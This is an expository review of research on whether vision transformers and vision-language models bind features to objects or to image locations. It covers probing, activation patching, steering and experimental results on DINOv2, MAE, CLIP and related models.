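# Object binding versus location coding in vision and vision-language models

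## What it means for a feature to belong to an object or to a place

Object binding, in psychology and in machine learning, means representing which features belong to the same object, for example that the square in a picture is red and the circle is blue. Location coding means representing what is at each place in the picture, regardless of which object it belongs to. Most current vision models start from places. They divide the picture into a grid of small squares and compute a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. This procedure doesn't mark out objects, so a model that treats a car as one thing has learned to do so in training. Researchers have been looking for traces of this inside the models since about 2025, but it is hard to tell whether the information in the vectors is attached to objects or to positions.

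### From pixels to tokens

The standard design is the vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) set out. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, takes a sequence of vectors as input, so the image is first divided into square patches, each of which becomes one vector. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) used images of 518 by 518 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, which gives 37 rows of 37 patches, or 1,369 in all. A colour patch of this size holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, and a learned matrix W converts them into a vector of the model's working width: e = tW, where t is the raw patch and e its embedding. The model then updates this vector at every layer, and the patch's vector at any layer is called its patch token.

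The original design also places an extra learned vector, the class token (CLS), at the front of the sequence and uses its final state as a single summary vector for the whole image. Some models compute the summary vector by averaging the patch tokens instead.

Patches exchange information through attention. In each layer, learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the model takes the dot product of its query with every token's key, divides by √d (d is the number of entries in each query or key), and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average all the values and adds the result to the token. In matrix form, the weighted average is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so the patch on a car's bonnet can gain information from the patch on its wheel only through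 attention. Any grouping across patches must also happen through attention.

Attention ignores the order of its inputs, so the model needs a separate signal for position. The original design adds a learned vector p to each patch once, at the start: x = e + p. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which leaves the tokens unchanged and rotates the queries and keys at every layer, through angles that depend on the patch's row and column. Position then affects the dot product only through the offset between two patches. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) compared four models of each kind in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*. In the models with added vectors, they found a small set of features, about 20 out of 3,840 in the main model, most of which respond to a band of one or two neighbouring rows or columns. Together the bands tile the grid like a coordinate system. Shuffling these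 features among the patches, with the image unchanged, cut accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test, by 24 to 31 points. The rotary models have no such features and compute position repeatedly inside attention. When the researchers switched the rotations off in the first six of twelve layers, the later layers rebuilt 50 to 71% of the lost spatial structure.

The position signal is particularly important for binding because a model needs it to tell identical patches apart. Li and colleagues prove that if two exact copies of a patch have the same position vector, or none, they have the same query, key and value, and therefore the same attention weights and output. The same argument applies at every later layer, so the two tokens remain identical throughout the model. At least in a still image, then, any representation of "this car rather than that one" must originally derive from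 location. It is still an open question whether the representation continues to depend on location afterwards.

A vision-language model answers questions about images in words. Its two main parts are a vision encoder, which produces patch tokens as described above, and a language backbone. A projector converts the patch tokens to the format of word vectors, and the backbone processes them in one sequence with the text. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that the image tokens come first and a mask stops each token from attending to later ones, so the question's tokens can attend to the image tokens but not the reverse. In LLaVA, the model from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projector is a single learned matrix.

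Later models compress the grid of patches before it reaches the language backbone. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, so each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of features into one token. A merged token can cover parts of two objects, in which case their features already share a vector when they enter the language backbone. The backbone also encodes position a second time. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes rotary positions there for time and for the two dimensions of the image, and *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) reports that the newer Qwen3.5 also preserves the two-dimensional coordinates of its visual tokens. Qwen3-VL also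 adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the backbone, so the image does not pass from encoder to backbone at a single point.

### The binding problem

*Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two pictures, one of a red square and a blue circle, the other of a blue square and a red circle. Both contain the same features (red, blue, square and circle), so they can't be distinguished by a list of features, which *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature code. A model could have a separate unit for every combination of features, but just thirty features (ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures) make a thousand combinations, and the units would not help with a combination that was absent from training.

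A red square's colour and corners appear in the same part of the picture, but the grid of patches does not by itself determine that they belong to the same object. A patch seldom holds a whole object. In the synthetic images of Assouel and colleagues, each shape spans a two-by-two block of patches, and a car in a photograph may cover hundreds. The model has to link those patches together and keep them separate from the patches of the next car, which may overlap the first. To answer a question such as "what colour is the square?", the model must also get from the shape to the colour through something they share, which could be a place or an object.

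Psychologists faced this choice long before vision transformers existed. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people register simple features such as colour and orientation in parallel across the visual field, then join them into objects by focusing attention on one location after another. In this theory, features are bound through their location. Without attention they may be joined wrongly, producing illusory conjunctions. When people searched for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, each extra item added about 60 milliseconds to search time, compared with about 3 milliseconds when a single feature identified the target. Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs (1992) gave the object a larger role. They proposed the object file, a record that stays connected to one thing and gathers information about it. They briefly showed letters inside a moving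 box, and, as Pylyshyn (2001) recounts in *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision*, a letter's effect on later responses travelled with the box instead of staying where the letter had been. Pylyshyn himself proposed the visual index, a pointer that works like the word "this" and stays attached to a thing without using any of its properties, including location. As evidence, he cites experiments in which people tracked up to five moving targets in a field of ten identical items with more than 85% accuracy. A simulated strategy of storing each target's location and returning to the nearest item did far worse. In a later chapter, Pylyshyn (2009) treats the index as the link between an object file and its object.

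Assouel and colleagues compare Pylyshyn's visual indexes to the position identifiers they find in vision-language models. The comparison is loose, because a visual index is supposed to stay with an object when it moves, while a position identifier comes from the layout of the scene.

### Four codes and two red cars

"Place" and "object" are too coarse as alternatives, and the experiments call for four. A location code belongs to a position in the image and stays put when the object there moves or another takes over. A relative-order code gives an object's place among the other objects, leftmost or second from the top, whatever its absolute position. An object code belongs to one particular object, moves with it, and differs between identical twins. A category code is common to all objects of a kind, so it is the same for two identical cars. (Huang and colleagues use "object code" differently,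 for a list of the feature combinations that a scene contains.)

A hypothetical picture shows two identical red cars, A on the left and B on the right. It is much like a test image that Li and colleagues built, which contains two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. We can ask what happens to the vector component that marked car A when we make one of three changes to the picture.

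| Kind of code | A shifts a little, still left of B | A and B swap places | A red boat replaces A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Stays behind; A takes on the code of its new place | The cars exchange codes | Stays; the boat takes it over |
| Relative-order | Stays with A, still the leftmost | The cars exchange codes | Stays; the boat takes it over |
| Object | Moves with A | Each car keeps its own code | Disappears; the boat has a new one |
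| Category | Moves with A | No difference, since both cars have the same code | "Car" gives way to "boat" |

A small shift in position identifies the location code, while introducing the boat distinguishes codes that depend on layout from codes that depend on what is there. The boat should be red so that colour stays constant and any change in a code must reflect something else.

The swap, which seems the most telling test, requires video. Because the cars are identical, the pictures before and after are the same pixel for pixel, and a model given one still image computes the same activations for both. Only a model that receives the movement itself can have an object code that survives the swap. With still images, an experimenter can test only part of the definition, whether the patches of one car have something in common that the patches of its twin lack. Using two different objects makes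 the pictures differ, but colour and shape then move with the object, so a code for "red square" will behave like a code for that individual.

Distinguishing location from relative order requires a separate test, such as holding an object still while rearranging its neighbours. Assouel and colleagues kept one object in the centre of a three-by-three grid and placed three others around it in four different ways, so that it was in turn the top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right member of the group.

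The four codes do not exclude one another. A patch token has room for many components and may hold "column 12", "leftmost" and "car" together. Huang and colleagues define an object by its set of features and rule out two objects with exactly the same set. They remark that location often separates objects that are otherwise alike. Under that definition, the twin cars are two objects only because "left" and "right" count among their features, so the question of whether a feature belongs to the object or to its place cannot arise for them.

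### Why ordinary pictures mix the codes up

Singal (2026) points out in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* that two patches of the same object usually lie close together in a photograph, so a classifier that only links neighbouring patches will appear to recognise objects. Distance, object size and object class are also correlated in natural images. Large objects, for instance, contain more pairs of distant patches, so an apparent effect of size may be an effect of distance. Singal therefore sorts the pairs into bins of similar distance or size and compares them only within a bin.

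Patches of one object also tend to look alike, as do neighbouring patches in general. Mannes and colleagues note that nearby tokens would therefore resemble each other even in a model with no position signal. To control for this, they shuffle the patch contents across the grid but leave each slot's position signal in place. Any spatial order that remains in the activations must come from position. But shuffling also breaks up every object in the picture, so the test isolates the location code and gives no information about an object code.

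Experiments on people have also confounded objects with their locations. In a 1985 study, Mary Jo Nissen gave people one property of a stimulus, such as its colour, and asked for its location and shape. The chance of reporting both correctly equalled the chance of getting the location from the colour times the chance of getting the shape from the location. Nissen concluded that people use location to get from one feature to another. Pylyshyn replied that the objects in such studies never moved, so the results are also consistent with people first picking out the object and then reading off its properties. Separating the two accounts would have required objects that moved during the trial.

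### Probes, patching and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's frozen activations. In the simplest case, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in one token to predict something like the patch's column. The same-object probe takes two tokens and predicts whether they show one object. High accuracy on new images shows that a simple calculation can recover the information, but not that the model uses it. It also does not always show what the information is. A probe trained to identify "car A" from a token will succeed equally well on a location code, a relative-order code or an object code, unless the test images include cases where these codes would give different answers. Singal points out that a powerful probe may also construct a relation that the representation does not make readily available. He repeats his main measurements with three types of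 probe and compares them with plain similarity between tokens. A probe's failure does not show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form too complicated for the probe.

Changing the activations and measuring the effect addresses the first weakness. After Mannes and colleagues set their positional features to zero in one model, a probe found a patch's exact position 22.9% of the time, down from 99.7%. Zeroing an equal number of random features left the probe's accuracy at 99.1%. This comparison is needed because almost any damage to a network has some effect.

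Activation patching replaces part of the activations from one input with those from another. Take the version that Assouel and colleagues use. The clean input is an image with a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, together with the words "This image contains a red square and a", and the right continuation is "blue". The modified input has the same words, but the shapes have exchanged places. The experimenter runs the model on both, copies the output of chosen attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) at the words "red square" from the modified run into the clean one, and lets the clean run finish. If those heads pass on where the square is, the model now has the wrong place for it, takes the square to be the object still to be named, and answers "red". The score for the effect is

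s = (M(c\*)[a\*] − M(c\*)[a]) − (M(c)[a\*] − M(c)[a]),

where c is the clean run, c\* the patched run, a the original answer, a\* the answer that the hypothesis predicts, and M(c)[a] the model's raw score for answer a in run c. With invented numbers: if "blue" scores 5 and "red" 2 before patching, and "blue" 3 and "red" 4 after it, then s = (4 − 3) − (2 − 5) = 4.

A high score shows that the copied activations can change the answer in the predicted direction. But copying transfers everything that differs between the two runs, so if the inputs differ in more than one way, the score can't show which difference mattered. For example, swapping the two shapes changes both their absolute positions and their left-to-right order, so a high score is compatible with a code for either. A low score may mean only that the network also holds the information elsewhere, or restores it later, as rotary models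 do with position.

Steering changes a model's activations by adding a vector that is not taken from any single run. To make a model describe the left of two animals instead of the right, Assouel and colleagues average a head's output over many images in which the left animal is the target, do the same for the right, and add the difference: new output = old output + α(d_left − d_right), where α sets the strength. Averaging reduces the influence of the particular animals and colours, so steering is a better test than patching of whether a code is independent of content. It shows that a direction is enough to alter the answer, but not that the model relies on that direction without steering, and a large α can push activations into a range that no real image produces. Assouel and colleagues tried a range of strengths and numbers of heads and reported the best combination, so their success rates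 describe steering at the best settings they tried. They also jittered the animals' positions, which weakens any tie to an exact spot, but one animal was always clearly to the left of the other. The vector may therefore encode "left side of the picture", "first in order", or some of each.

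## Reading from pairs of patches whether they show the same object

Li and colleagues reasoned that if a vision transformer groups patches into objects, its tokens should contain information about whether two patches belong to the same object, because attention compares tokens two at a time. They call this relation IsSameObject, and the same-object signal is the information two tokens contain about it. They looked for this signal by using several probes on the frozen tokens of DINOv2, a family of vision models that Meta trained on unlabelled images, and compared DINOv2 with models trained in other ways.

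### What each probe tests

Every probe takes two tokens, x and y, from the same layer and estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that they show the same object. In the formulas, σ is a function that maps any number to that range, and b is a learned constant. Swapping x and y does not change the result.

The linear probe computes σ(Wx + Wy + b), where x and y are the features of the two patches and W is a single row of weights. It tests whether a weighted sum of features is enough to tell whether the patches show the same object. A weighted sum is not enough, largely regardless of the vision model. Each patch contributes its own score, s, and the probe predicts "same" when the two scores and b add up to more than zero. If it correctly predicts "same" for two patches of a car and for two patches of a tree, then 2s(car) + b and 2s(tree) + b are both positive. Their average, s(car) + s(tree)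 + b, must then be positive too, so the probe wrongly predicts "same" for a car patch and a tree patch.

The diagonal quadratic probe, σ(xᵀWy + b), multiplies the two tokens entry by entry. W has weights only on its diagonal, so the score xᵀWy is w₁x₁y₁ + w₂x₂y₂ and so on. This probe would do well if the signal sat in a few dedicated entries of the token. The full quadratic probe, σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b), also multiplies different entries together, and so tests whether the signal is spread across many of them. W₁ compresses a token into a shorter vector, and W₂ is W₁ with the signs of some rows reversed. Each row picks out one direction in the tokens. If x and y agree along that direction, the score rises when W₂ keeps the row's sign and falls when W₂ reverses it.

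Two further probes label each patch separately and then compare the labels. The category version turns the tokens into probabilities over object categories, p = softmax(W_c x + b) and q = softmax(W_c y + b), and computes p·q = Σ p(c)q(c), the chance that independent draws from p and q give the same category. It cannot distinguish two cars, so its accuracy shows how well a probe can do using category alone. The identity version replaces categories with individual objects. "Object 3" can mean a different object in each image, so the researchers gave this probe ten slots and matched them to the real objects during training. It should do as well as a direct comparison if each token contains a readable label for its object.

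The quadratic form closely resembles an attention score. If W_Q and W_K are a head's query and key matrices, the dot product of x's query and y's key is (W_Q x)·(W_K y) = xᵀW_QᵀW_K y. The full quadratic probe contains the same expression with different matrices, but it treats the two tokens symmetrically, which a head need not do. In principle, a single head in the next layer could therefore compute the same-object score and use it to determine which patches to draw information from.

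### Accuracy on photographs

Li and colleagues trained the probes on ADE20K, a set of photographs with their objects outlined and labeled. In each round of training, they drew 64 random patches from an image and used the pairs among them. Most pairs show different objects, so always predicting "different" is right 72.6% of the time. In DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onward and reached 90.2%.

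The researchers then applied the quadratic probe to other models. The baseline is already 72.6% accurate, so raw accuracies understate the differences between the models. The table therefore also gives the share of the baseline's 27.4% error that each probe removes. For DINOv2-Large, this is (90.2 − 72.6) / 27.4, or 64%.

| Model | Training task | Best accuracy | Baseline error removed | Depth of best layer (0 to 1) |
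|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | Match different views of an image | 86.7% | 51% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | Same | 87.5% | 54% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | Same | 90.2% | 64% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | Same | 88.8% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | Predict ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | Match images with captions | 82.9% | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% | 14% | 0.13 |

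Even the 14% for MAE (masked autoencoder) may be too high, because a single threshold on the distance between two patch embeddings scores 77.16%, slightly more than MAE's probe. Relative to that baseline, DINOv2-Large still removes 57% of the error, the supervised model 31% and CLIP 25%.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because DINOv2 processed each picture whole, while CLIP received it cut into regions of 224 by 224 pixels, its normal input size, so that both models would have the same grid of patches. Patches in different regions could not exchange information, so CLIP had less opportunity to connect the two ends of a large object.

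Li and colleagues conclude from the ranking of the probes that the signal is quadratic, spread over many entries of the token, and finer than category. The linear probe's poor result is weak evidence that the signal is quadratic, since a sum of separate scores would fail at any test of sameness. The conclusion about category is also less certain than it seems, because the category probe learned to name categories while the quadratic probe trained directly on the pairs, which could explain part of the gap.

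The pairs also seldom require anything finer than category. When Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, reconstructed the procedure, only 1.0% of the pairs came from two different objects of one category. A probe that recovered every category perfectly, and nothing about individuals, would go wrong on only about that 1%. An accuracy of 90.2% is therefore compatible with a category code. On a different set of photographs, Sabri and colleagues found that category agreement alone gave an AUC of 0.948 on pairs of this type. (AUC is the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, and chance is 0.5.)

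### Whether the training task explains the differences

Li and colleagues attribute the ranking of the models to differences in their training objectives. DINOv2 is trained to produce matching outputs for differently cropped and altered views of one image. The views contain the same objects, so this training favours features that persist with an object. ImageNet labels usually name the main object in a picture. Captions contain phrases such as "the red car", which the researchers suggest could act as a pointer that groups the car's patches. MAE is trained to reconstruct missing patches, and the researchers take its low score as evidence that models acquire binding through particular training objectives rather than automatically from the architecture. They say further analysis is needed to explain how different objectives produce binding.

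Labels and captions would more naturally teach a category code, because the word "car" fits two identical cars equally well. The models also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. Later experiments disagree about MAE. Singal also found it weak. On COCO, another collection of photographs with outlined objects, the probe's AUC was 0.54 for MAE and 0.85 for CLIP, each measured at one layer. But three other groups found MAE much stronger.

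Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, tested whether a vision model's tokens can be used to tell if two dots on a photograph lie on the same object. They placed the dots so that same-object and different-object pairs were equally far apart, then trained a small two-layer network on the final-layer tokens at the two dots. People doing the same task were right on 90% of trials. The network reached 80.7% with MAE's tokens, 76.5% with those of the original DINO, and 70.6% and 72.2% with those of two supervised transformers. The original DINO has a training objective similar to DINOv2's. DINOv2 learned from a large dataset, unlike MAE and the original DINO, so the scale of the data may explain some of DINOv2's lead.

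Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained the same kind of quadratic probe on pictures of two identical coloured blobs, so the probe could not use category to tell them apart. MAE scored highest, as it did when Sabri and colleagues measured how well the attention weights in each model's best head distinguish individual objects. They compared pairs of patches within one object to pairs from two objects of the same category, matched for the distance and direction between patches.

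| Test | Chance or baseline | DINOv2 | MAE | Supervised | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: pairs in photographs, accuracy | 72.6% | 90.2% | 76.3% | 84.2% | 82.9% |
| Singal: pairs in photographs, AUC | 0.5 | – | 0.54 | – | 0.85 |
| Adeli and colleagues: two dots, accuracy | 50% | 89.0% | 80.7% | 70.6–72.2% | – |
| Tartaglini and Lepori: identical blobs, accuracy | 50.1% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 95.5% | 90.4–91.3% |
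| Sabri and colleagues: attention within one category, AUC | 0.5 | 0.795 | 0.812 | 0.648 | 0.779 |

MAE comes first only in the two tests that remove category as a cue. A plausible explanation is that its tokens keep detailed information about place and outline, which is enough to separate twins, but are less organised by category. Differences in model size, layer and image resolution between the experiments might also contribute. Whatever the reason, MAE's low score on ADE20K does not show that it fails to separate objects.

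### Identical red cars

To study what the signal consists of, Li and colleagues assume that each token is the sum of two parts, h = f + b. The feature part f contains the patch's attributes, such as texture and shape, in the context of the rest of the image, and the binding part b contains information about which other patches belong with that patch. The idea comes from work on language models, where added vectors appear to link names to their attributes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a clean split is a simplification and needs more testing.

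Identical objects offer a way to isolate b. We can take patch i on car A and the corresponding patch on an exact copy, car B. Their features should be almost the same, so subtracting one token from the other leaves roughly the difference in binding:

Δᵢ = h(Aᵢ) − h(Bᵢ) ≈ b(Aᵢ) − b(Bᵢ).

If Δᵢ is about the same for every i, the patches of each car share a common marker. Li and colleagues used four copies of a red car and made sure the patch grid cut each copy the same way. They subtracted car A's tokens from those of B, C and D, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the first three components, the differences formed three clusters, one each for B, C and D, and flat boundaries could separate them. They conclude that the signal occupies only a few dimensions and that each car has its own binding vector.

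A location code could produce the same clusters. The researchers count any difference in position as part of the binding component b. Suppose the tokens contained no binding, only appearance and a position component p(r, c) = ru + cv, where r is the row, c is the column, and u and v are fixed vectors. If car B lies m rows below car A and n columns to its right, every patch of B differs from its counterpart in A by mu + nv. All the differences for B then fall on one point, and those for C and D fall on two others. Real position signals are less regular, but they do have a linear component. Sabri and colleagues found that in one attention head of DINOv2-Base, a linear function of row and column explains 67% of how the average key varies across the image.

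Subtracting corresponding patches also removes the evidence that could distinguish a location code from an object code. A location code changes gradually from one end of a car to the other, whereas an object code stays the same throughout the car and changes abruptly at its edge. To test for this difference, we would need to compare pairs of patches within one car with equally distant pairs that span two cars.

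Tartaglini and Lepori's results with blobs suggest that position alone can often reveal whether two patches show the same object. The researchers disrupted the outlines by rotating each blob's patches or shuffling them within the area the blob covered. The best accuracy fell only to between 81% and 87%, depending on the model. Since both blobs have the same colour and neither has an intact outline, most of the remaining accuracy must come from where the patches lie.

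Li and colleagues also tracked how the probe's scores change across the layers of DINOv2-Large, using their test image of three red cars and a red boat. In early layers, the probe gives high scores to pairs of patches with similar surfaces, such as the red paint of a car and of the boat's hull. In the middle layers, the high scores are increasingly limited to patches from the same object. In later layers, the probe groups patches by category, so patches from different red cars also score highly.

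In a simpler image, with two identical cars and a boat, the cars become harder to tell apart as the model joins up the patches of each one. In early layers, the scores for two patches of the same object cluster around 0.5, which favours neither answer. They move towards 1 with depth, although some pairs stay near 0 even in deep layers. Scores for pairs from different objects correctly stay near 0 until about layer 12. After that, the scores for pairs with one patch from each car climb, and many are close to 1 by the final layer.

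The researchers suspected that the loss of position information was responsible. They trained a linear probe at each layer to recover a patch's coordinates, and the error rose markedly at layer 21 of 24. They think the network first uses position to separate things that look alike, then discards it and uses the freed capacity for information about meaning. The timing fits only partly, because the cars start to merge well before layer 21. The result doesn't favour an object code either, because we would expect the separation of the cars to weaken as position fades if it was positional all along.

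Some of the loss may come from the probe rather than the model. Each layer has its own probe, trained on ADE20K, where distinguishing objects of the same category hardly affects the score. A late-layer probe can therefore score well by relying on category, even if the tokens still contain information that distinguishes the cars. This would also explain why accuracy on ADE20K peaks at layer 18, when the identical cars are already merging.

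Sabri and colleagues found that late layers can still distinguish identical objects. They pasted pairs of identical zebras onto natural backgrounds, in nine combinations, and examined one attention head in layer 10 of 12 in the Base versions of DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. In every scene, the patches of one zebra drew on a different region of the image than the patches of the other. Because these regions differ in location, the result doesn't establish whether the layers use an object code to distinguish the zebras.

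### Attention and the same-object signal

If the signal guides attention, patches that the probe links at one layer should attend to each other at the next. Li and colleagues tested this on the image with two cars and a boat. They found almost no correlation between same-object scores and attention in early layers, and a modest one in the middle layers (r = 0.163 and r = 0.201 in the two cases they highlight). Chance is an unlikely explanation, based on a permutation test, which compares the result with randomly rearranged data (p < 0.001). In deeper layers, some pairs receive high attention despite low same-object scores. Li and colleagues suggest the model may be reusing background patches for internal computation.

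Li and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that the model uses the signal to allocate attention, and note that attention also serves many other purposes. Squaring the two values shows that the score accounts for only 3% to 4% of the variation in attention weights. A correlation of this size could also arise if the model did not use the signal, because nearby and similar patches tend to have high same-object scores and may get high attention weights for other reasons.

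Other results show a stronger link between attention and objects. In Sabri and colleagues' test within one category, the best DINOv2 head separated individuals with an AUC of 0.795, compared with 0.563 for plain similarity between tokens. Most heads did much worse, so combining heads in one measurement would understate the relationship. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the queries, keys and values of the original DINO all contain information about objects. Many of the relevant heads were in layers 8 to 10 of 12, and 4 of the 12 heads in the final layer contained little of this information. However, the paper's method separates objects from background and does not test whether the model can tell an object from another that looks the same.

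### Shuffling and injecting the signal

Li and colleagues then altered the signal inside DINOv2-Large to see what depended on it. They worked at layer 18, where their probe was most accurate, and defined a patch's binding vector as b = hᵀW, using the matrix W from the trained probe. In the shuffle test, they exchanged these vectors at random among half or all of the patches in an image. In the injection test, they used the true outlines of the objects to move each patch's vector towards the average for its object:

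b̃ᵢ = (1 − α)·b̄ + αbᵢ,

where b̄ is the average over the object. An α of 1 changes nothing, and an α of 0 gives all patches of one object the same vector.

They measured performance on two kinds of segmentation, the division of an image into labelled regions. Semantic segmentation requires only the category of each patch, while instance segmentation also requires separating individual objects. The score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, then averaged. For each condition, they retrained the linear layers that produce the segmentations. They also calculated the DINO loss (lower is better), the part of DINOv2's training objective that compares outputs for different views of an image.

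| Change at layer 18 | Semantic mIoU | Instance mIoU | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14% | 35.14% | 0.6182 |
| Shuffle half of the patches | 41.03% | 31.39% | 0.6591 |
| Shuffle all patches | 39.20% | 28.19% | 0.6749 |
| Inject, α = 0.5 | 44.91% | 36.37% | – |
| Inject, α = 0 | 43.59% | 37.02% | – |

The loss has no values for injection because that test uses small crops of the image, which change how the patches divide it.

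Shuffling all the patches lowers the instance score by about 20% of its original value and the semantic score by about 11%. Full injection raises the instance score by 1.88 points and slightly lowers the semantic score. We would expect this pattern if the binding vectors contained some information about individual objects. Li and colleagues go further in their abstract and infer from the harm caused by disrupting the signal that binding serves the training objective.

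But shuffling these vectors almost certainly disrupts more than binding. In the pairs used to train the probe, whether two patches share a category almost perfectly predicts whether they show the same object, so the directions in W probably include a good deal of category information. The drop in semantic segmentation also suggests this, because that task doesn't require telling individual objects apart. Singal found that the signal weakens as patches of one object get further apart, so W may also draw on location, and shuffling may disrupt that too. Multiplying by W also rescales the directions it selects, so b is not simply the part of the token that lies along them.

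Shuffling also gives patches vectors from elsewhere in the image, creating combinations that the later layers don't normally receive. A natural control would be to shuffle the same number of random directions, or directions that predict category but not individual objects. Li and colleagues report neither control, so we can't tell how much of the damage is specific to the same-object signal.

The injection test avoids some of this damage but has a different weakness, because it uses the objects' true outlines. When every patch of an object gets the same vector, the segmentation layer can use it to group those patches, whatever the vector originally represented. Even an average colour or position would help to mark out the object. The improvement shows that a retrained layer can use this information when researchers supply it, but is only weak evidence that DINOv2 uses its own version.

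Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal relationship between binding and performance on later tasks. They tested only segmentation, so it is unknown whether the signal helps with tasks such as visual reasoning. They also studied binding only between patches. A model could represent that two patches show the same car and still fail to connect "red" with "car" when it answers a question.

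## What the same-object signal depends on: distance, category and continuous outlines

A probe that used only the distance and similarity between two patches would identify many same-object pairs in photographs, even if the tokens did not represent the object as a unit. Singal measured how the same-object signal varies with distance and category in photographs. Tartaglini and Lepori drew pairs of identical shapes and broke up their outlines.

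### Distance between patches

Singal followed the probing method of Li and colleagues but trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so that always answering "different" would be right only half the time. Most of the measurements use ADE20K and two 24-layer models, DINOv2-Large and DINOv3-Large. To separate the effects of distance and object size, Singal compared near and distant pairs among objects of similar size. The table gives the probability of a "same" answer for two patches of one object at layer 6 of DINOv3. Sizes and distances are in patches.

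| Distance between patches | Objects of 8–16 | Objects of 16–32 | Objects of 32–64 | Objects of 64+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 22–32 | – | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The probability falls with distance in every size band, but within a row it mostly varies little with size. Singal concludes that the signal depends on distance, not size. The lower rows are weaker evidence for this than the upper ones because they compare objects of different shapes as well as sizes. An object of 8 to 16 patches can contain two patches 15 apart only if it is very thin, like a pole, or if something in front splits it into pieces. The most distant bins also contain few pairs.

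Singal summarises the decline with a formula:

P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

Here d is the distance between the patches, a is the strength of the distance-dependent part at zero distance, λ is the distance at which that part falls to exp(−1), or about 37%, of a, and c is a constant floor. On COCO, an early layer of DINOv3 gives λ ≈ 5.5 patches and c ≈ 0.43. At 15 patches, the distance-dependent part is therefore exp(−15/5.5), or about 7%, of a.

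Singal does not report a, but it is about 0.37 if the nearest pairs, whose probability is 0.69, are about two patches apart. The formula then gives 0.43 + 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.57 at 5.5 patches and 0.43 + 0.37 × 0.065 ≈ 0.45 at 15, close to the 0.44 that Singal measured beyond 15 patches. CLIP's probability declines more slowly to nearly the same floor (λ ≈ 7.6, c ≈ 0.42), so at 15 patches its distance-dependent part still has about 14% of its full strength. MAE's signal was too close to chance to fit a curve.

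The same-object signal declines with distance under all three types of probe, but the size of the drop varies considerably. In DINOv3, the drop from pairs under 4 patches apart to pairs over 15 apart is 0.19 with the full quadratic probe, 0.33 with a probe that multiplies only matching entries of the two tokens, and 0.44 with a small neural network. In DINOv2, the drops are 0.44, 0.32 and 0.36, respectively. Which model looks more local therefore depends on the probe. The drop is more than twice as large in DINOv2 with the quadratic probe, but slightly larger in DINOv3 with the neural network.

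The decline with distance also depends on the layer. In DINOv2, λ grows from 7.1 patches a quarter of the way through the network to 15.7 at the output, and the floor falls from 0.53 to near zero. The floor at the output is an extrapolation, because the distance-dependent part still has about a third of its strength at 17 patches, where Singal's data become sparse. A near-zero floor therefore doesn't mean that distant pairs score near zero. Singal is confident that the decline exists but treats the fitted lengths as rough.

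### Why the floor is harder to interpret than the decline

Singal regards the decline as close to expected, because features vary smoothly across an image, which makes neighbouring patches similar. Singal finds it more informative that the probability levels off at a floor, that the floor seems to vary with object category, and that both results recur on COCO.

The training pairs could also produce the decline, because two patches from different objects tend to be further apart than two patches from one object. *Objects as Addresses* reports that ranking pairs on COCO by nearness alone gives an AUC of 0.79, even when both objects belong to the same category. If the tokens contain any information about position, a well-trained probe should use it and assign a lower probability to "same" as distance grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the appearance of two patches favours "same" by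 4 to 1. If nearby pairs in the training set show the same object three times out of four, the combined odds are 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92. If distant pairs do so only one time in five, the odds are 4 × ¼ = 1 to 1, and the probability drops to 0.50, although the patches match equally well.

Singal argues that the decline comes from the representation because all three types of probe show it. But all three were trained on pairs drawn in the same way, so the pairs could have biased them all. Training the probes on same-object and different-object pairs with equal distances would show whether this happened. Singal lists the statistics of object masks, position signals and the tendency of attention to stay local as possible causes of the decline, but does not claim to have separated them.

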